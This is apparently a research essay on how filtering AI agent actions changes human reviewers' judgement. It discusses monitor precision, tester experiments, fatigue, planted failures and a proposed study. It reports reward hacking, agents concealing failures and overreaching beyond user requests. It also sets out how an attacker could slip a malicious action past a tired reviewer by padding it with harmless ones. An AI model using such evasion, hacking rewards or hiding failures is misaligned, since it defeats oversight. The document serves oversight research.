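Reviewers can face a large workload even when a monitor misses almost nothing. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises research in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacks, but the auditors produced 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The research is probably Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), since both pieces discuss the same $400,000 investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In that investigation, METR, which evaluates AI systems,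 had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI to help read them.

Precision in the auditing research was 2,000 ÷ 5,000, or 40%. This ratio alone doesn't reveal how good the auditors were, because it depends on how common hacks were among the runs. With a 98% catch rate, several combinations fit:

| Share of runs with a hack | False alarm rate that gives 40% precision |
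|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 3% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 40% | 98% |

A 40% precision could therefore come from auditors who rarely accuse honest agents or from auditors who accuse almost all of them. Precision also falls as hacks become rarer, whatever base rate the researchers used. If a company's agents hack a tenth as often as those in the research, and the error rates stay the same, the auditors will raise 3,000 false alarms for only about 200 catches. Precision will be about 6%, even though the auditors still catch 98% of the hacks.

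## How filtering is likely to change human judgement of agent actions

AI developers already filter agent actions before people see them, but there is little direct evidence of how this changes people's judgement. Any prediction has to start from how well people judge unfiltered actions. The largest experiment on this suggests that people stop very few dangerous ones.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

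Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its requests to run commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

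The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline resembles the prevalence effect, since each harmless prompt gives a tester more reason to think that dangerous ones are rare. But it could also be habituation, in which approving becomes automatic whatever the tester believes about the danger. Both effects and tiredness increase with every harmless prompt, so the experiment can't separate the three. Separating them would require comparing testers who had answered the same number of prompts but seen different numbers of dangerous commands. Careful testers may also have answered fewer prompts, which would leave a larger share of hasty testers in the group that reached 50.

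The cause matters because a filter changes both the number of prompts and the base rate. Fewer prompts should reduce habituation and tiredness, but that benefit appears limited, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If a filter only reduced the number of prompts, reviewers might catch only about 17% of the harmful actions that reached them. A larger improvement would have to come from the higher base rate, the flag itself or better information about each action.

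The artificial setting could have skewed the result in either direction. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on real projects, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, which it published when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The headline figures cover only dangerous commands, so a person or program that refused every command would have scored 100%.

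### Why people reject plans more often than commands

In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic treats the contrast as a sign that people approve commands by reflex. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that people approved 93% of permission requests, so refusals fell from 7% to 3% by August. That fall could be due to growing habit, better-behaved agents, or a change in who uses the program.

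Plans and commands appear at different rates, and users may also reject them for different reasons. A user can read a plan in plain language and compare it with her own idea of how the work should go. She may reject it because she wants a different approach, not because she thinks it is dangerous. Plans that a user wants to change are probably far more common than dangerous commands, so she could reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands while reading both with equal care.

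Commands are also harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. A reviewer who sees one such prompt a day may be more alert than one who sees a hundred, but she still can't tell what the script will do unless the prompt includes an explanation.

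Approving plans instead of commands would not solve this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But an agent can depart from a sensible plan, and a user who has approved the plan may pay less attention to the agent's actions.

### What a person adds after the classifier

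Anthropic's results show how often the testers and the classifier caught the same commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| All | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If people had the final say on the commands that the classifier flagged, and judged them as the testers did, the system would stop 137 of the 1,053 commands (13%), slightly fewer than people stopped on their own. A small improvement in their judgement would be enough to do better than unfiltered human review, since they would need to refuse 15.3% of the flagged commands (143 of 937) instead of the observed 14.6%.

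Matching the classifier is much harder. A reviewer who can only uphold or clear its flags can never catch more harmful actions than it does, and she catches fewer if she clears any that are harmful. If people reviewed every action and either the reviewer or the classifier could block it, they would catch 943 harmful actions, only six more than the classifier alone.

Human review of blocked actions is therefore worthwhile only if it clears false alarms. In the earlier auto mode example, the classifier's two stages blocked 83 harmful and 400 harmless actions out of 100,000. The table shows the results of human review at different levels of reviewer performance. The first row uses the testers' catch rate on flagged commands and assumes that reviewers clear false alarms as readily as users approve ordinary requests. The other rows use invented figures.

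| Reviewer's catch rate | Share of false alarms cleared | Harmful actions released | Harmless actions released | Harmless per harmful release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6% | 97% | 71 | 388 | 5 |
| 50% | 80% | 42 | 320 | 8 |
| 80% | 70% | 17 | 280 | 17 |
| 95% | 50% | 4 | 200 | 48 |

If reviewers caught harmful actions at the same rate as the testers, reviewing blocked actions would be worthwhile only if allowing a harmful action did less than about five times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. A more suspicious reviewer would clear fewer false alarms but let through far fewer harmful actions for each false alarm cleared. Even then, the benefit may be small in auto mode, where the agent can often find another route after a false block.

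Log monitoring has no automatic block to fall back on. If the reviewer dismisses a correct flag, nobody investigates, so her catch rate matters even more.

### Simulating an overloaded reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how the number of flags affects safety. Turan labelled 125 agent actions, many chosen because they were hard to judge, and 83 of the 125 called for approval or blocking. A model scored each action's risk, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until reaching capacity. After that, each further review lowered the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

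With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through, because the reviewer was exhausted for much of the session. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy escalated 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when everything was escalated.

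This result depends on an assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges. Real reviewers can miss a great deal before they get tired, as Anthropic's testers did. The curve also depends only on the number of actions reviewed, so the simulated reviewer is equally reliable whether half of them or one in a hundred are dangerous. The simulation therefore supports sending people fewer items, but it doesn't show how a higher base rate of dangerous actions would affect them.

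It also illustrates how an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by surrounding a malicious action with harmless ones. When the filter escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of getting past the reviewer. When the filter escalated only 26%, the attack failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

### Experiments in which bad items were common

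*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closest to testing a filtered queue. Participants with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. A group of 34 people decided on all 18 actions. For a second group of 44, a language model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions, so they decided only on the other ten.

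The filter kept all seven overreaching actions and raised their share of the actions shown from 39% to 70%. An ideal reviewer who knew this would have become more suspicious. Participants in the filtered group instead approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the unfiltered group, and approved six of the seven more often. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that the filter made people stricter.

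Refusals of necessary actions are weak evidence in the other direction. The completion rates imply that people in the filtered group refused about 11% of the necessary actions they saw, compared with 6% in the unfiltered group. But the filtered group saw only three necessary actions, all of which the model had flagged as doubtful. If about half of the unfiltered group's refusals of necessary actions involved those same three, both groups refused them at about the same rate.

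This was a weak test of the prevalence effect. Participants spent about 11 minutes on the whole study, which gave them little time to learn how common overreach was, and overreach was already common without the filter. The groups also differed in more than the base rate, since one group knew that software was making some decisions. Some of the overreach was probably welcome, since more than 80% of people in both groups approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

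A high base rate doesn't guarantee a high catch rate either. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious. With a conventional approval prompt, people stopped only 45% of the malicious requests. This is still over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, but the people, tasks and dangers were too different to attribute the gap to the base rate.

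Two-thirds of the malicious requests were harmful only because of earlier steps. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved recipient after filling it with data the user had said not to share. A prompt that showed only the last step left out the evidence people needed.

| What people saw | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
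| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.5 | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full history | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

Better information raised the catch rate while the base rate stayed at 50%. Only 20 people used each interface, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Gaube and colleagues list detectable errors as one of the conditions for effective oversight, and even a suspicious reviewer can be unable to detect an error when shown only the command. Filtering could help indirectly, because someone with ten items to review can spend longer on each than someone with a thousand.

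A third experiment suggests that a one-sided queue can make people doubt their own correct answers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied systems that decide easy cases themselves and pass uncertain ones to people. Although such a filter selects for uncertainty rather than suspicion, it can still change the mix of cases people see. In a chest X-ray dataset where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, three methods passed on about 10% of all images but 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

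In the human part of the study, 226 people classified galaxies as smooth or not smooth, with no feedback. They correctly identified 79% of the smooth galaxies when 10% of the images were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were. This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, which predicts that people miss more of a category when it is rare.

After a long run of the same answer, people were more likely to switch to the wrong one. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix. A reviewer of agent actions who did the same might uphold ten correct flags in a row, then clear the next to avoid seeming too harsh. The explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of galaxy images, but it fits the colour experiments, in which people without feedback relied on their own pattern of answers.

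### What carries over from radiology

The arithmetic of filtering is the same for mammograms and agent actions. The prevalence effect probably applies to both too, but it seems to depend on reviewers having a reliable sense of the base rate, and people who review agent actions have few ways to get one. A user who refuses a command rarely learns whether it would have caused harm. If she approves it, she learns of a mistake only when the damage becomes visible.

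Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as harmful, since no test can settle the question as a biopsy can for cancer, and people accept different levels of risk. Turan had a language model label his 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 (zero means no agreement beyond chance, and one means complete agreement). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. People may disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers do. Where they disagree, a reviewer who catches few harmful actions may be applying a different standard rather than paying too little attention, and that standard could shift as the queue changes.

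An agent's command also differs from a mammogram in that it often follows a plausible explanation of why the task requires it. According to Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI argue that people reviewing an agent's code tend to accept the agent's stated intentions. Their analysis relies on public descriptions of company practices, so it identifies this risk but doesn't measure it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports.

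A user who reviews a flagged action may have been reading the agent's explanations throughout the session, and those explanations could lead her to overrule a correct flag. Anthropic withholds them from auto mode's classifier.

Users also have to supervise the agent while trying to get their own task finished. A radiologist has no comparable reason to want a particular mammogram cleared. In Yan's study, some participants wrote their own permission rules, and most chose to have the agent ask each time. They later approved 24 of 56 overreaching actions that they had said the assistant should never take. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on perceived risk, trust, time and fatigue. A flag may make an action seem riskier, but it doesn't reduce the user's time pressure.

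Staff who review logs of their colleagues' agents are more like radiologists, because reviewing is their job and they don't need the agent's task to succeed. Radiology is therefore probably a better guide to log review than to permission prompts, although log reviewers still face uncertain labels and persuasive explanations.

### More suspicious, or more dismissive?

There are good reasons to expect filtering to make reviewers more suspicious. They are less likely to approve a prompt out of habit if it appears once a day rather than every minute. The flag is also evidence that the action may be harmful, especially for a user who is worse than the classifier at judging the command. And a reviewer who approves a flagged action that then destroys a database will find the mistake harder to justify than missing one command among hundreds. A more suspicious reviewer would read more slowly, catch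 more harmful actions and refuse more legitimate ones.

But filtering could also lead reviewers to ignore flags. In the auto mode example, five in six flags are false, and 49 in 50 would be false if harmful actions were ten times rarer. A reviewer who clears every flagged action will usually be right, and the habit will strengthen each time a cleared action proves harmless. Experts can also discount flags heavily, as the Stockholm panel did with exams that only the AI had flagged.

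A reviewer can clear most flags without being careless. The table gives the ideal rates in three cases for a reviewer with a d′ of 1, which is plausible when the harmless actions in the queue also look alarming.

| Share of queue that is harmful | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Ideal catch rate | Ideal false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | Equal | 14% | 2% |
| 17% | 10 times | 89% | 59% |
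| 2% | 10 times | 14% | 2% |

The same reviewer should approve most flagged actions in the first and last cases and refuse most of them in the middle one. A developer that wants suspicious reviewers therefore needs to raise the precision of its flags or convince reviewers that misses are very harmful. Better information would also help, because it would raise d′ and ease the tradeoff between misses and false alarms.

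Organisations can become dismissive in the same way individuals do. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, companies tend to remove monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. A rule against a rare disaster may look useless for years, but if a company removes it, the actions it would have flagged end up among the unflagged items instead of in the review queue.

A user approving her own agent's actions seems more likely to become dismissive than a dedicated log reviewer, because she wants the work to continue and has less time to investigate. This is an inference from their different incentives. The small difference in approval rates that Yan reports is consistent with it but can't confirm it.

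### Planted failures as a check

An organisation can test which way its reviewers have shifted by planting dangerous actions in the queue and counting how many they catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers. For permission prompts, the software can change the displayed text to show a dangerous command without running it. For log review, staff can add recorded sessions with known problems.

The planted actions should be ones that the first stage flags. If they are more obvious than the harmful actions that normally reach the queue, the measured catch rate will be too high. The organisation also needs to plant harmless actions that look alarming but that the user has clearly authorised, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

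An organisation needs roughly 100 planted failures to estimate a catch rate to within about ten percentage points. A team that reads 50 sessions a week and adds five with planted failures would need 20 weeks to reach that number, and the resulting catch rate would be for the team as a whole rather than for any one reviewer.

Planting failures also changes the reviewer behaviour it is meant to measure. If one of the 50 sessions is harmful, adding five planted failures raises the base rate from 2% to 11%, and five of the six harmful sessions are then planted. The laboratory evidence suggests that this may make reviewers better at finding similar problems, or just more willing to report one. In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, changing only the mix of items with known answers shifted people's errors on the rest. An organisation that plants failures for a month and then stops can't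 assume that the measured catch rate will last. Planting failures at a steady rate makes the measurement more relevant to everyday review.

### The missing experiment

To learn how filtering affects judgement, researchers need to show people the same actions while varying the base rate of violations and whether a flag is visible. Hossain and colleagues also call for studies that vary the base rate. The design below would vary both while keeping the number of prompts constant, which Anthropic's experiment couldn't do.

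Each participant reviews 200 agent actions, each shown with the user's request and the relevant history. Everyone sees the same 20 test actions, of which four are harmful and 16 are harmless but alarming. The other 180 actions are all harmless in the low-rate groups and include 36 harmful ones in the high-rate groups, so the base rate is 2% or 20%. The harmless actions have the same mix of plain and alarming cases at both rates.

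Half of each group sees a flag on every action, with a statement that a monitor found it suspicious. The other half sees no flags and hears nothing about a monitor. This gives four groups:

| | 2% harmful | 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No flag shown | Resembles an unfiltered stream | Effect of base rate alone |
| Flag shown | A queue with mostly false flags | A queue with better flags |

The researchers compare groups only on the 20 test actions, which are identical for everyone, so any difference in catch or false alarm rates comes from what surrounded those actions or from the flag. Placing the test actions early for some participants and late for others would separate the effect of rarity from that of the number of prompts. If catch rates fall late in the session only in the low-rate groups, rarity matters. A similar fall in every group would point to tiredness or habituation.

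A visible flag might raise the catch rate when 20% of actions are harmful and lower it when only 2% are. That would support the suspicious prediction at the higher precision and the dismissive prediction at the lower one. If people who see no flags catch fewer of the same harmful actions when 20% are harmful than when 2% are, they would be behaving like the people who classified galaxies.

Participants should get no feedback at first, since real reviewers rarely get any. In later versions, researchers could tell some participants the base rate, give them feedback on a sample or show them the agent's explanation. Researchers would also need several experts to label the actions beforehand, and should separately analyse those the experts disagree on.

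Researchers should state how serious each error is, so that they can compare people with an ideal reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did this with an AI reviewer checking figures drafted by another AI. Each check took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile once the error rate exceeded 4.5%. The AI reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but not in the way the ideal calculation predicted. The test doesn't show what people would do, but the same method would work with them.

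The experiment would be affordable. It would need about 310 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%, assuming a modest correlation between each person's four decisions on the harmful test actions. Detecting a ten-point difference in the flag's effect between base rates would take about four times as many participants, roughly 1,240, which is close to the number of testers Anthropic hired.
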